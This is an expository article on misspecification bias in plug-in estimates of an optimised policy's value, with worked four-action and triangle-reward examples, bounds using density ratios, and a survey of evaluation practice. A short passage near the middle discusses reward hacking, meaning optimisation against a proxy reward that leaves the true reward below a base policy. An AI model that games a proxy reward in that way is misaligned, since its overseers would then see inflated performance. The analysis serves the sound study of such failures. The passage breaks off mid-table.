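# Misspecification bias in plug-in estimates of an optimised policy's value

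## What a plug-in performance estimate is and when its predictor is misspecified

A plug-in performance estimate is a forecast of how well a decision rule will do, computed from a statistical model's predictions instead of observed outcomes. Researchers use these estimates when they have optimised a rule on past data and cannot easily try it out. The forecast's accuracy depends on how well the model predicts the outcomes of the actions that the rule selects. More data often improves the model, but may not if the true relation between actions and outcomes lies outside the family of functions that the model can represent. Statisticians call such a model misspecified.

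### The procedure

An analyst first collects examples that each pair an action or output with a measured outcome. The analyst uses them to fit a predictor, a function that scores every possible action, including actions that appear rarely or never in the data. An optimiser then searches for a policy (a rule or generator that chooses actions) whose choices score well on the predictor. Finally, the analyst reports the predictor's average score over the policy's choices as the policy's value. The same predictor is therefore used both to find the policy and to estimate its value.

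*Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies* (Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami, 2023) describes the procedure in drug design, where a predictor fitted to already measured molecules replaces costly laboratory work in evaluating generators of new ones. In *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018) fitted employment models to past refugee placements, assigned new arrivals to the locations that maximised predicted employment, and reported predicted gains of roughly 40 to 70% over existing practice. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies language-model training in which developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, then optimise the language model against its scores.

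Plug-in estimates are attractive because some outcomes are missing from the data. A refugee who went to one city has no recorded outcome in any other, and nobody has synthesised a molecule that a generator has only just proposed. Plug-in estimates also don't always mislead. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026) re-estimated the gains from refugee matching in the United States with methods that draw directly on recorded outcomes, and found results similar to the original ones.

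### Definitions

Let x stand for an action or output. If the decision depends on circumstances, such as a refugee's background or a user's prompt, x includes both the circumstances and the action. The true reward f*(x) is the mean of the outcome one cares about when the choice is x. A policy pi gives each x a probability pi(x), and its true value J*(pi) is the sum of pi(x) f*(x) over all x. For any other function f, J(pi, f) is the same sum with f in place of f*. The plug-in estimate is J(pi, f^), where f^ is the predictor that the analyst fitted to a finite sample.

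In some fields, a policy's best outputs matter more than its average output. Kajino and colleagues allow for this by applying a utility function to the reward before averaging. A steep exponential, for example, gives most of the weight to the top molecules. Their analysis then omits the utility and uses the plain average. Drawing more samples from the policy and running the predictor on them easily reduces the averaging error, so the error that matters is in f^.

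The data distribution P gives the frequency of each x among the examples. If an earlier policy chose those examples, as placement officers did for the refugees, that policy is called the logging policy. P and pi usually differ, because the purpose of optimising is to make different choices. The mean outcome at a given x, however, must be the same in the data as in use. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) states this assumption explicitly, under the usual name of covariate shift, meaning that the frequencies change but f* does not. The assumption can fail. If placement officers had sent the most employable refugees to one city because of something they saw but did not record, the data would make that city look better than it is, and no choice of model would correct the error. Bansak and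 colleagues therefore require that unobserved characteristics did not determine past assignments.

The model class, F, is the set of functions that a training procedure can return, such as all straight lines, or all neural networks of a given size that read given inputs. A predictor is well specified if F contains f* and misspecified if it does not. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) uses the same definition. Well specified is sometimes called "realizable".

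With unlimited examples from P, chance variation in the sample would disappear and the procedure would return a single function, the best-fitting predictor f_inf. For least squares, Amortila and colleagues describe f_inf as the projection of f* onto F, which is the member of F with the smallest mean squared distance from f*, weighting each x by its frequency in P. If F contains f*, that distance is zero and f_inf equals f* at every x that occurs in P. Otherwise, the difference f_inf(x) - f*(x), called the misfit at x, can remain nonzero at some x however large the sample grows.

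### An example with four actions

This invented example is small enough to check by hand. There are four possible actions, the true reward of action x is 4x - x^2, and the model class consists of straight lines.

| Action x | Frequency in the data P(x) | True reward f*(x) | Best-fitting line f_inf(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 4.8 |

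Under these frequencies the mean action is 1 and the mean reward is 2. The variance of x is 1, and its covariance with the reward is 1.4. Least squares therefore gives a slope of 1.4 and an intercept of 2 - 1.4 = 0.6, so the line is 0.6 + 1.4x.

The true reward peaks at x = 2 and then falls, but the line keeps rising, so an optimiser that maximises the line picks x = 3. The plug-in estimate of this policy's value is 4.8, but its true value is 3. The estimate is too high by 1.8, the line's misfit at x = 3. The policy's true value is also 1 below the 4 available at x = 2, but that loss comes from choosing the wrong action and is not an evaluation error. The policy still improves on past practice, since the actions in the data had an average reward of 2. The real gain is 1, while the reported gain is 2.8.

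The line in the table is the one that unlimited data would produce. A finite sample would give a slightly different line, and a larger sample would bring the estimate closer to 4.8, not to 3.

The best fit depends on both the class and the data distribution. If all four actions were equally frequent, the best-fitting line would be 1 + x, and the optimiser would still pick x = 3, but the estimate would be 4. The best-fitting quadratic would be 4x - x^2 under either set of frequencies. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* therefore notes that a mismatch between the data and the cases of interest is a serious problem when the model is misspecified. A well-specified model fitted to enough data needs no correction for this mismatch.

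The line 1 + x is off by exactly 1 at every action, and no straight line has a smaller worst error. Amortila and colleagues measure how misspecified a class is by a worst error of this kind, which is 1 for the straight lines. Least squares on the original frequencies nevertheless selects a line that is off by 1.8 at x = 3, because only a tenth of the data lie there.

### Flexible predictors

Modern predictors can still be misspecified, although few are as rigid as a straight line. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, call the distance between the best member of a class and the truth the approximation error. They point out that it vanishes for universal approximators, among which they count many deep neural networks. But a network is a universal approximator only if it is allowed to grow, and even then it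 can only approximate functions of its inputs. The predictor in the molecule experiments of Kajino and colleagues had one hidden layer of 96 units, and its input was 1,024 bits encoding each molecule's small substructures. With that input, a network of any size gives the same score to two molecules with the same bits, even if they behave differently in the laboratory.

Some widely used predictors are not flexible. Many studies of molecular design have optimised logP, a measure of how a compound divides between octanol and water, computed by a standard software package. Kajino and colleagues point out that the package's formula is itself a linear model fitted to experimental values. Researchers often treated the formula as an accurate simulator, and their generators often produced unrealistic molecules that scored well.

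Regularisation means the penalties and other restraints that keep a flexible model from fitting chance patterns in a finite sample. Jiménez and colleagues show that it can bias predictions even when the model class contains the truth. If the restraint fades as data accumulate, f_inf still equals f*, and more data would remove the error. If the analyst holds the restraint fixed, it also shapes f_inf, and the predictor then behaves like a misspecified one even though f* is in the class. Whether a predictor is effectively misspecified therefore depends on the function that the whole training procedure would return on unlimited data, which the richness of the class only partly determines.

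### Label noise and wrong outcomes

Outcomes can differ at the same x. One of two refugees with the same recorded background in the same city may find work while the other does not, and annotators may disagree about which of two responses is better. This label noise does not change f*, because f* is the mean outcome at each x. Suppose the outcome at x = 3 in the example were 2 or 4 with equal probability. The mean would still be 3, the best-fitting line would still be 0.6 + 1.4x, and the estimate would still converge to 4.8 with more data. Noise makes f^ vary from sample to sample, but this variation shrinks as the sample grows. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) draws the same distinction in the terms of experimental physics, calling variation due to limited data a statistical uncertainty and misspecification a systematic one.

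A fitted model does not automatically separate its own systematic errors from noise in the outcomes. Jiménez and colleagues show that when a model also estimates how noisy the outcomes are, its systematic errors inflate that estimate. In the four-action example with noiseless outcomes, fitting a straight line together with a single noise variance would give a variance estimate of 0.84, although the true variance is zero. An analyst could easily mistake this for irreducible randomness and leave the model unchanged.

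Measuring the wrong outcome is a different fault from misspecification. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, cites a health-care algorithm that developers had trained to predict costs as a proxy for medical need, and that systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that, with unequal access to care, white patients are more likely to seek treatment and so incur higher costs than equally sick patients from racial minorities. A predictor of cost could be correctly specified, and the plug-in estimate could forecast cost accurately, while the programme still enrolled the wrong people. Neither a richer model class nor fresh data on costs would reveal the problem, since both take cost as the standard. The choice of outcome is also open to question in the refugee studies,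 though less seriously. Bansak and colleagues optimised employment at 90 days in the United States because resettlement agencies must report it and nobody tracks later employment. Whether 90 days is the right horizon is a separate question from whether their model could represent employment at 90 days.

Writers on AI alignment apply "misspecified" to objectives as well as to models, which can cause confusion. When Aouad and colleagues write of the overoptimisation of "a misspecified objective function", they mean an objective that departs from what people want for any reason. A predictor is misspecified in a narrower sense, when its developers have fitted a class of functions that cannot reproduce the outcome, and this can happen even if they measured exactly the right outcome.

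### Where the name comes from

Kajino and colleagues took "plug-in" from the plug-in principle in statistics. In its simplest form, the principle is to approximate a feature of a distribution, such as its mean or a quantile, by the same feature of a sample (StatLect, *The plug-in principle*). Efron's *Second Thoughts on the Bootstrap* (2003) gives a textbook example, the standard error of a proportion observed in n trials. The formula, the square root of p(1 - p)/n, contains the unknown true proportion p, so statisticians use the observed proportion instead. Kajino and colleagues describe the same substitution with functions, where the analyst uses f^ in place of f*, once when training the generator and again when evaluating it.

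The analogy is imperfect because an observed proportion approaches p as the sample grows, whereas f^ approaches f_inf, which may not be f*. Kajino and colleagues split the total error into two parts and named the part that results from this difference, J(pi, f_inf) - J*(pi) averaged over samples, the misspecification bias. A year earlier, *Biases in In Silico Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods* (Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami, 2022) had used the longer name "model misspecification bias".

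The estimate is older than this name for it. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, call it the direct method. They point out that analysts typically fit the reward model without knowing which policy they will evaluate, so the model may be accurate mainly for actions that the policy never takes. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, call it model-based evaluation and found it in nearly all the papers they surveyed. They use "plug-in approach" for an earlier step, choosing the action with the highest predicted outcome.

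## Splitting the error and finding the size and sign of the misspecification bias

The error in a plug-in estimate is J(pi, f^) - J*(pi), the reported value minus the value that the policy really obtains. Adding and subtracting J(pi, f_inf), the policy's value according to the best-fitting predictor, splits this error into two parts:

J(pi, f^) - J*(pi) = [J(pi, f^) - J(pi, f_inf)] + [J(pi, f_inf) - J*(pi)]

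The first bracket is the sampling part, which exists because the data are finite and shrinks with more data. The second is the misspecification bias, B(pi), which more data does not change. Kajino and colleagues prove the same split for averages over possible samples, since a different sample would have produced a different optimised policy.

### What each part depends on

The sampling part is the difference between f^ and f_inf over the outputs the policy favours. It tends to be large when the sample is small, the labels are noisy, or the policy concentrates on outputs the sample barely covers.

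Using one sample both to choose the policy and to score it tends to make the sampling part positive. Suppose that f^ equals f_inf on average over samples and that the optimiser finds the policy with the highest score on f^. In any one sample, this policy scores at least as well on f^ as the policy that is best under f_inf. Averaged over samples, the reported value is therefore at least the highest value of any policy under f_inf, which is at least the average value of the chosen policies under f_inf. Kajino and colleagues prove this and show that the average sampling part shrinks in proportion to 1/N once the number of examples, N, is moderately large. In a single sample, the sampling part can have either sign, and its typical size is of order 1/sqrt(N).

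The sampling part could have a nonzero average even if the analyst chose the policy without looking at the sample, because some training procedures return an f^ that differs from f_inf on average. A penalty that pulls small-sample fits towards zero causes such a difference. An analyst can estimate the sampling part's average with the bootstrap, which repeats the whole procedure on resampled data.

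For a given policy, B(pi) is a fixed number that depends on the model class, the data distribution, the training procedure and f*, but not on f^. The sample matters only because it influences which policy the optimiser picks. A larger sample may lead to a different policy with a larger or smaller bias.

In a similar-looking split from learning theory, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) divides a trained model's excess loss into approximation error (the class is too small), estimation error (the data are finite) and optimisation error (training stops short of the best fit). None of these can be negative, and all three concern average loss over one fixed population, whereas B(pi) can be positive or negative and averages over outputs that an optimiser selected. In the four-action example, the approximation error in squared loss is 0.84, the line's mean squared misfit over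 the data distribution. That number alone does not determine the bias of 1.8.

### More data in the four-action example

Suppose the labels in the four-action example have noise with a standard deviation of 1. The optimiser picks x = 3 whenever the fitted line slopes upwards. At N = 100 the slope is 1.4 with a standard error of about 0.16, so the optimiser picks x = 3 in practically every sample. The reported value is then the height of the fitted line at x = 3.

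| Sample size N | Standard error of the reported value | 95% interval, if centred on 4.8 | Misspecification bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 4.06 to 5.54 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 4.57 to 5.03 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 4.73 to 4.87 | 1.8 |

The true value is 3, which lies outside the interval even at N = 100. More data narrow the interval and make the result look more convincing, but they don't reduce the bias, which is about 5 standard errors at N = 100 and about 48 at N = 10,000.

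Label noise accounts for only about a third of the sampling variance in the table. Each labelled action x moves the fitted height at x = 3 by roughly (2x - 1)/N times the label's distance from the best-fitting line, and that distance includes both the noise and the line's misfit. The noise contributes 5.0/N to the variance and the misfit contributes 9.2/N, which gives a standard error of sqrt(14.2/N). Misspecification also makes the estimate more variable, because the fitted line depends on which actions are sampled. The usual regression formula gives 0.30 at N = 100, which is too small, because it assumes equal error variance at every x. Even a correct standard error describes only the distance between f^ and f_inf.

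### The density ratio

B(pi) is the misfit averaged over the policy's outputs. Bastani and colleagues derive the same expression for the bias in decision problems, as do London and Joachims (2020), in *Offline Policy Evaluation with New Arms*, for recommendation systems. Let w(x) = pi(x)/P(x) be the density ratio, the number of times more often the policy produces x than the data contain it. Then

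B(pi) = E_P[w (f_inf - f*)],

where E_P means an average over the data distribution. In the example, the four actions contribute 0.24, -0.30, -0.12 and 0.18 to the line's average misfit over the data, and these cancel exactly. The policy that always chooses x = 3 has w = 10 there and w = 0 elsewhere. It removes the first three contributions and multiplies the last by ten, which leaves 1.8.

This form is useful because an analyst has examples from P and either knows w or can sometimes estimate it. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) writes the plug-in error in the same weighted form, but with the observed outcome in place of f*. This substitution works because label noise averages out.

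The identity requires P to give some probability to everything the policy produces. A newly proposed molecule can meet this requirement even if nobody has measured it, as long as the process that generated the data could have produced it. The requirement fails for entirely new kinds of action, such as recommending music or films that did not exist when the system collected its data. London and Joachims study policies that recommend such items. For these items w is infinite, and we cannot estimate the misfit from the data. The bias is still the average misfit over the policy's choices, but its size depends on how the predictor extrapolates.

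### Bounds on the size

The average misfit cannot exceed the average absolute misfit, because positive and negative misfits can cancel. London and Joachims use this bound and call the average absolute misfit the reward regression risk. Kajino and colleagues use a looser bound, which follows from Jensen's inequality, that the square of B(pi) is at most the policy's average squared misfit. The two bounds agree when the policy always makes one choice, as in the example, where both give 1.8.

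These bounds show where the error comes from, but computing them requires true rewards for the policy's outputs. Least squares chooses f_inf to minimise the average squared misfit over P, while the bias depends on the misfit over pi. This is covariate shift, which causes error that persists with unlimited data only when the class is misspecified. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), the standard reference, proposed weighting each training example by the density ratio. Optimisation adds a complication because the predictor must be fitted before pi exists. London and Joachims describe this as a circular dependency, in which the best predictor depends on the policy and the policy depends on the predictor.

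A bound based on quantities measured on P must account for the mismatch between P and pi. If w never exceeds some constant C, the average squared misfit over pi is at most C times the average over P. Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification and prove that the error of least squares can be amplified by nearly the full factor. In their construction, the class has two members. One is off by a small amount e everywhere. The other is exact except on a region holding a fraction 1/C of the data, where it is off by about sqrt(C) times e. Both have about the same mean squared error on the data, so a slight difference can make least squares choose the second. A policy that stays inside that region then has an error of about sqrt(C) times e. With C = 25 and e = 0.1, the error grows from 0.1 to 0.5, and the bias is just as large if the errors in the region share a sign.

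A better bound is available for least squares with an intercept. Such a fit has an average misfit of exactly zero over P, because otherwise one could reduce the squared error by shifting the whole function up or down. Subtracting 1 from w therefore leaves the bias unchanged, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

|B(pi)| = |E_P[(w - 1)(f_inf - f*)]| ≤ sqrt(chi-squared) × (root mean squared misfit over P).

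The chi-squared divergence of the policy from the data is E_P[(w - 1)^2], the variance of the density ratio. In the example, it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9. The bound is therefore sqrt(9 × 0.84) = 2.75, while the true bias is 1.8.

If past placements sent refugees to ten cities equally often, and a policy sends each refugee to one of them, w is 10 at the chosen city and the divergence is again 9. A root mean squared misfit of 0.05 in the probability of employment would then allow a bias of up to 0.15. The bound quickly becomes useless as outputs get longer. If a text has 100 independent steps and the mean squared density ratio at each step is 1.1, the mean squared ratio for the whole text is 1.1^100, or about 14,000, and the bound is about 117 times the root mean squared misfit.

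Noisy labels also loosen the bound in practice, because the squared error measured on held-out data includes the noise variance as well as the squared misfit. In the example with noise, this sum is 1.84, which gives a bound of 4.07. A tighter bound requires an estimate of the noise variance, for instance from repeated measurements at the same x.

### Policies with no bias

If the policy reproduces the data distribution, w equals 1 everywhere and a least-squares fit with an intercept has zero bias. In the example, the line gives the logging policy its correct value of 2. Logistic regression with an intercept also has zero bias in this case, so an accurate plug-in value for past practice doesn't show whether the class can represent f*. Because the bias for past practice is zero, the bias for a new policy equals the reported gain over past practice minus the real gain, which is 2.8 - 1.0 = 1.8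 here.

Some policies that differ from past practice also escape the bias. Call a class linear if adding or scaling its members always gives another member, as with straight lines. Least squares leaves a misfit that is uncorrelated over P with every function in such a class. Let w_F be the member of the class closest to w in mean square over P. Since w_F contributes nothing to the weighted average,

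B(pi) = E_P[(w - w_F)(f_inf - f*)].

Only the part of the density ratio w that the class cannot represent contributes to the bias. When the policy always chooses x = 3, the closest line to w is w_F = 2x - 1, and the remainder w - w_F is 1, -1, -3 and 5 at the four actions. The mean square of the remainder is 5, so the bound improves to sqrt(5 × 0.84) = 2.05.

Econometricians use the same formula for the bias from leaving a relevant variable out of a regression. *Long Story Short* (2021) expresses that bias as the covariance between the error in the regression and the error in the weights. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) applies the result to data with non-random selection and reports the share of the weights that the smaller class fails to capture. In the four-action example, that share is one half. *A Simple and General Debiased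 Machine Learning Theorem with Finite Sample Guarantees* (2021) uses the same projection. Because w_F gives the correct policy value for every reward function in the class, only functions outside the class can distinguish it from w.

In the omitted-variable case, the predictor's input contains too little information about each output. Take a fully flexible predictor of molecular properties whose only input is a list of substructures. The function w_F(x) is then the average of w over all molecules with the same list as x. The bias arises only if molecules with the same list differ in their true properties and the generator changes their relative proportions. The predictor scores these molecules equally, so optimising against it doesn't favour one over another, but the way the generator builds molecules may still make their proportions differ from those in the data.

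The table compares the policy that always chooses x = 3 with a policy that mixes all the actions except x = 0. The mixed policy has w = x, which is a straight line.

| | Always x = 3 | x = 1, 2, 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Value according to the line | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Misspecification bias | 1.8 | 0 |
| Jensen bound (root mean squared misfit over pi) | 1.80 | 1.19 |
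| Bound from the largest density ratio | 2.90 | 1.59 |
| Chi-squared bound | 2.75 | 0.92 |
| Bound from the part of w outside the class | 2.05 | 0 |

The mixed policy has a higher true value than the optimised one, and its plug-in estimate is exactly right. The optimiser does not choose it because the line gives it a lower score. Distance from the data alone is therefore a poor guide to the bias. The direction of the change also matters, and in this example a moderate tilt towards higher x is harmless but a complete jump to the end is not.

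A checker may want to know only whether the policy improves on past practice. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study this question for reinforcement learning and define reward hacking as optimisation that leaves the true reward below that of a base policy. They assume only that the proxy (here f_inf) has a positive correlation r with the true reward under the base policy. A Cauchy-Schwarz argument shows that the true reward must rise if the predicted gain exceeds s × sqrt(1 - r^2) × sqrt(chi-squared), where s is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same correlation coefficient. In the four-action example, r^2 is 0.70 and s is 1.4, so the threshold is 2.30. The predicted gain of 2.8 exceeds it, and the policy beats past practice, though by 1.0 rather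 than 2.8. For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compute the chi-squared divergence over the states and actions that a policy visits, since a small change in behaviour can lead to situations that the base policy rarely reached.

### The sign

The bounds limit the size of the bias but leave its direction open. Let pi_f be the policy that maximises J(pi, f_inf), and let pi* be the truly best policy among the same candidates. Writing out the two biases and rearranging gives

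B(pi_f) - B(pi*) = [J(pi_f, f_inf) - J(pi*, f_inf)] + [J*(pi*) - J*(pi_f)].

Neither bracket can be negative, because pi_f has the highest predicted value and pi* has the highest true value. The error, predicted minus true value, is therefore always at least as large for pi_f as for pi*. In the example, pi* always chooses x = 2, where the line is too low by 0.6. The predicted gap is 4.8 - 3.4 = 1.4 and the true gap is 4 - 3 = 1.0. They sum to 2.4, which equals the difference between the two errors, 1.8 - (-0.6).

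This does not prove that B(pi_f) is positive, because B(pi*) can be negative and probably often is. For a linear class, the misfit is negatively correlated with f* over the data. The fit smooths out the peaks of the true reward, so the best actions tend to get scores that are too low. B(pi_f) is positive only if the two gaps outweigh this shortfall.

If some rule forbids x = 3, the line ranks x = 2 first, which is also the best permitted action, so both gaps are zero. The plug-in estimate is 3.4 and the policy obtains 4. The estimate can also be pessimistic without such a rule. If the true reward is x^2 and the data frequencies are unchanged, the best-fitting line is -0.6 + 2.6x. The optimiser correctly picks x = 3, but the estimate is 7.2 and the true value is 9. The bias is -1.8, the same size as in the original case but with the opposite sign.

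These two cases differ in curvature. A straight line overestimates the reward at the top of the range when returns diminish or turn down, and underestimates it when they accelerate. Rewards often level off or peak, for instance when a dose, a price or the length of an answer can become excessive, which is one reason to expect the plug-in estimate to be optimistic.

The number of candidates is a more general reason. When many actions have nearly the same true reward, their scores differ mostly because of misfit, and the optimiser picks an action whose misfit is large and positive. Bastani and colleagues describe this mechanism in refugee matching. A simple model scores some pairs of person and city too high and others too low, though its errors may average zero. Because the policy chooses a city separately for each person, it can select overrated pairs across the whole population. Bastani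 and colleagues expect the problem to grow with the number of features, because the optimiser then has more places to find such errors.

It is therefore sensible to assume by default that the estimate is too high when the optimiser has many similar candidates or pushes beyond most of the data. There is less reason to assume this when there are few options and the predictor ranks them correctly, because the gaps then vanish and the sign of the bias depends on whether the model class overrates or underrates the best option.

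### The optimizer's curse

Selection also produces optimism when the model is correct. An option is more likely to be chosen if the error in its estimate happens to be favourable, so the chosen option is expected to fall short of its estimate even if every estimate is unbiased. Bastani and colleagues trace this idea to Harrison and March in 1984 and to Smith and Winkler, who named it in 2006 in *The optimizer's curse*.

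If three options have the same true value and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. This disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their original simulation contained an error, so the table below uses the figures from their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

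| Separation between true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment, corrected | As first published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

At a separation of 1, the analyst picks the best option almost three times in four and still overstates its value by more than half a standard error on average.

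In the split at the start of this section, the optimizer's curse belongs to the sampling part. If each estimate is an average of N outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment for three equal options is 0.85/sqrt(N), or 0.085 at N = 100 and 0.0085 at N = 10,000. This decline is slower than the 1/N rate of Kajino and colleagues, whose expansion breaks down when options tie exactly. Now suppose the estimates come from f_inf and its misfits at the three options happen to look like draws from the same normal distribution. The same calculation then gives an expected disappointment of 0.85 for every N.

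The optimizer's curse and the misfit need different remedies. Measuring the chosen option again on new outcomes removes the optimizer's curse, because the new errors are unrelated to the choice. Refitting the straight line to 10,000 new examples from P does not remove the misfit, and the estimate is again about 4.8. Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction that pulls estimates towards a prior expectation, more strongly when the estimates are noisier. If the analyst measures noise by the standard error, this correction almost disappears in large samples, when only the misfit remains. A Bayesian could include the misfit in the model of the errors, but would need some evidence about its size.

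### Worst cases for linear predictors

A model class can contain a close approximation to the true reward at every action and still produce estimates with much larger errors, as Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) show in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*. They describe each action by d numerical features and assume that some linear function of the features is within e of the true reward at every action. There is no label noise, and the learner may choose which actions to measure. With about 4d log log d well-chosen measurements, least squares has an error of at most e(1 + sqrt(2d)) at every action. For 1,000 features and e = 0.01, this bound is 0.46.

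In the worst case, no method can remove the factor of sqrt(d) without a very large number of measurements. To be sure of finding an action within a tolerance t of the best, a learner may need at least half of exp[(d - 1)/8 × (e/t)^2] measurements. With 1,000 features and a tolerance of twice e, this is about 18 trillion. The proof gives the actions feature vectors that are almost at right angles to each other. A linear function can then be close to 1 at any single action and close to 0 at all the others, so linear functions can closely approximate every reward function that is 1 at one action and 0 elsewhere. The features therefore don't help the learner identify the rewarded action, and it has to search.

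An analyst with logged data cannot choose the measurements, but the same proof gives a bound for any data distribution. This bound replaces 2d with the leverage of the chosen action, a standard measure of how far its features lie from the bulk of the data. In the four-action example, e is 1 and the leverage of x = 3 is 5, so the misfit there cannot exceed 1 + sqrt(5), or about 3.2. If instead half of the examples were at x = 0 and half at x = 3, the best-fitting line would be f(x) = x, and the estimate for x = 3 would be exactly right. The line would still rate x = 2 at 2 instead of 4, so the optimiser would still not choose the best action.

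Lattimore and colleagues adapted their lower bound from *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019), which studies decisions made over many steps. Its hard case is a binary tree in which one final position gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing. A tree with 30 levels has more than 500 million final positions. An agent may need exponentially many attempts in the depth of the tree, even if it knows the whole tree and a linear function approximates the value of every policy well. Du and colleagues attribute the difficulty to distribution mismatch, meaning that the agent doesn't know in advance on which distribution its predictor needs to be accurate.

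Du and colleagues argue that their hard cases are not pathological, because almost any random choice of features produces one. Lattimore and colleagues say that their lower bound is somewhat worst-case, since not every set of features is hard, but add that random sampling produces a hard set with non-negligible probability. Both constructions hide the reward at a single point, and few practical problems closely resemble that, so sqrt(d) is better read as a limit on what one can guarantee than as a forecast of the bias.

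Ordinary prediction does not have this problem. Lattimore and colleagues note that when test examples come from the same distribution as the training data, the mean squared error of least squares is of order d/N + e^2. The number of features, d, affects only the first term, which vanishes with more data. A predictor can therefore have an average error close to e on fresh examples from P but a many times larger error at the action the optimiser selects.

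## Routine checks that do not reveal misspecification

Analysts usually defend a plug-in estimate by testing the predictor on new examples from P or by comparing it with other predictors fitted in the same way. Neither check uses the true rewards of the outputs that the policy selects. A predictor can therefore pass both even when the misspecification bias is large.

Bastani and colleagues surveyed how researchers justify such estimates in *Management Science*, a leading journal of quantitative business research. They looked for papers from 2015 to 2024 that fitted a model to data, used it to optimise a decision and presented the estimated improvement as a headline result. They used a language model to narrow 875 search results to 111, then read those in full and kept 55. Of these, 53 used a model to estimate the optimised policy's value.

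| Practice | Papers (of 53) |
|---|---|
| Scored the policy with the very model they had optimised | 35 |
| Appealed to the model's predictive accuracy | 25 |
| Appealed to stability, for instance across resampled data | 19 |
| Held out data to test predictions, but not to evaluate the policy | 11 |
| Reported a confidence interval for the improvement | 9 |
| Appealed to calibration | 7 |
| Trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data | 4 |

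The 18 papers that did not reuse the same model generally re-estimated one from the same family. None of the nine confidence intervals accounted for the optimisation. The survey covers only papers in one journal that advertise a gain, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Some of the gains may be real.

### Held-out accuracy

Held-out accuracy is the predictor's accuracy on examples that the analyst kept out of training. It gives a sound estimate of the average error over P, but not of the error at the chosen action. Bastani and colleagues use an example with a triangle-shaped true reward to show how much the two errors can differ.

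An action is a number t between 0 and 1. The true reward rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to a peak of 10 at t = 0.99, then drops to 0 at t = 1. Past actions were drawn uniformly at random from this range, outcomes have no noise, and the data are unlimited. The model class consists of straight lines through the origin.

For a peak of height h at t0, least squares gives a slope of

E_P[t f*(t)] / E_P[t^2] = [(1 + t0)h/6] / (1/3) = (1 + t0)h/2,

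which is 9.95 here. With e = 1 - t0, the mean squared error is e(4 - e)h^2/12, or 0.33. The rewards in the data have a variance of 8.33, so the line explains 96% of it.

The optimiser picks t = 1, where the line is highest. The plug-in estimate is 9.95, but the true value is 0. Since the actions in the data earned 5 on average, the analyst would report that the policy almost doubles past performance. About 98% of the line's squared error comes from the 1% of actions above the peak, and below the peak the line is never off by more than 0.15. As the peak moves closer to 1, the mean squared error approaches zero while the bias approaches 10.

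Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice. They needed it because their example has only one dimension. The result doesn't depend on the optimiser choosing a single point. A policy that chose evenly among the top 1% of actions would have a predicted value of 9.90 and a true value of 5.

Accuracy is still useful evidence about policies that stay close to the data. With a mean squared misfit of 0.33, the bound from the largest density ratio is 0.8 for a policy that at most doubles the frequency of any action, and 5.8 for one that multiplies the frequency of some actions by 100.

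An analyst could also check the errors by region. Among 1,000 held-out examples, about ten would have t above 0.99, with an average prediction of 9.9 and an average outcome near 5. Checking the highest-scoring examples separately would therefore reveal the error in this particular line. This check would not help if the data contained no examples similar to the policy's choices.

### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if, among examples with the same prediction, the average outcome equals that prediction. Analysts usually check this by sorting held-out examples into bins by prediction and comparing the average prediction with the average outcome in each bin. With ten equal bins, the line in the triangular example looks well calibrated. In the top bin the average prediction is 9.45 and the average outcome is 9.09, and in the other bins the two differ by at most 0.13.

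Finer bins would reveal the problem here, but even perfect calibration at every score doesn't rule out misspecification. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, give the extreme example of a language model that always predicts each token's overall frequency. This model is perfectly calibrated even though its predictions don't depend on the context.

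An invented example shows how missing information can lead an optimiser to a false gain. Half of all refugees speak English, and a lottery sends each refugee to city A or city B with equal probability. In either city, English speakers find work with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. The predictor's only input is a score that gives one point for speaking English and one for living in city A. With unlimited data, a fully flexible predictor predicts the average outcome for each score.

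| Refugee and city | Count | Predicted employment | True employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speaker, city A | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
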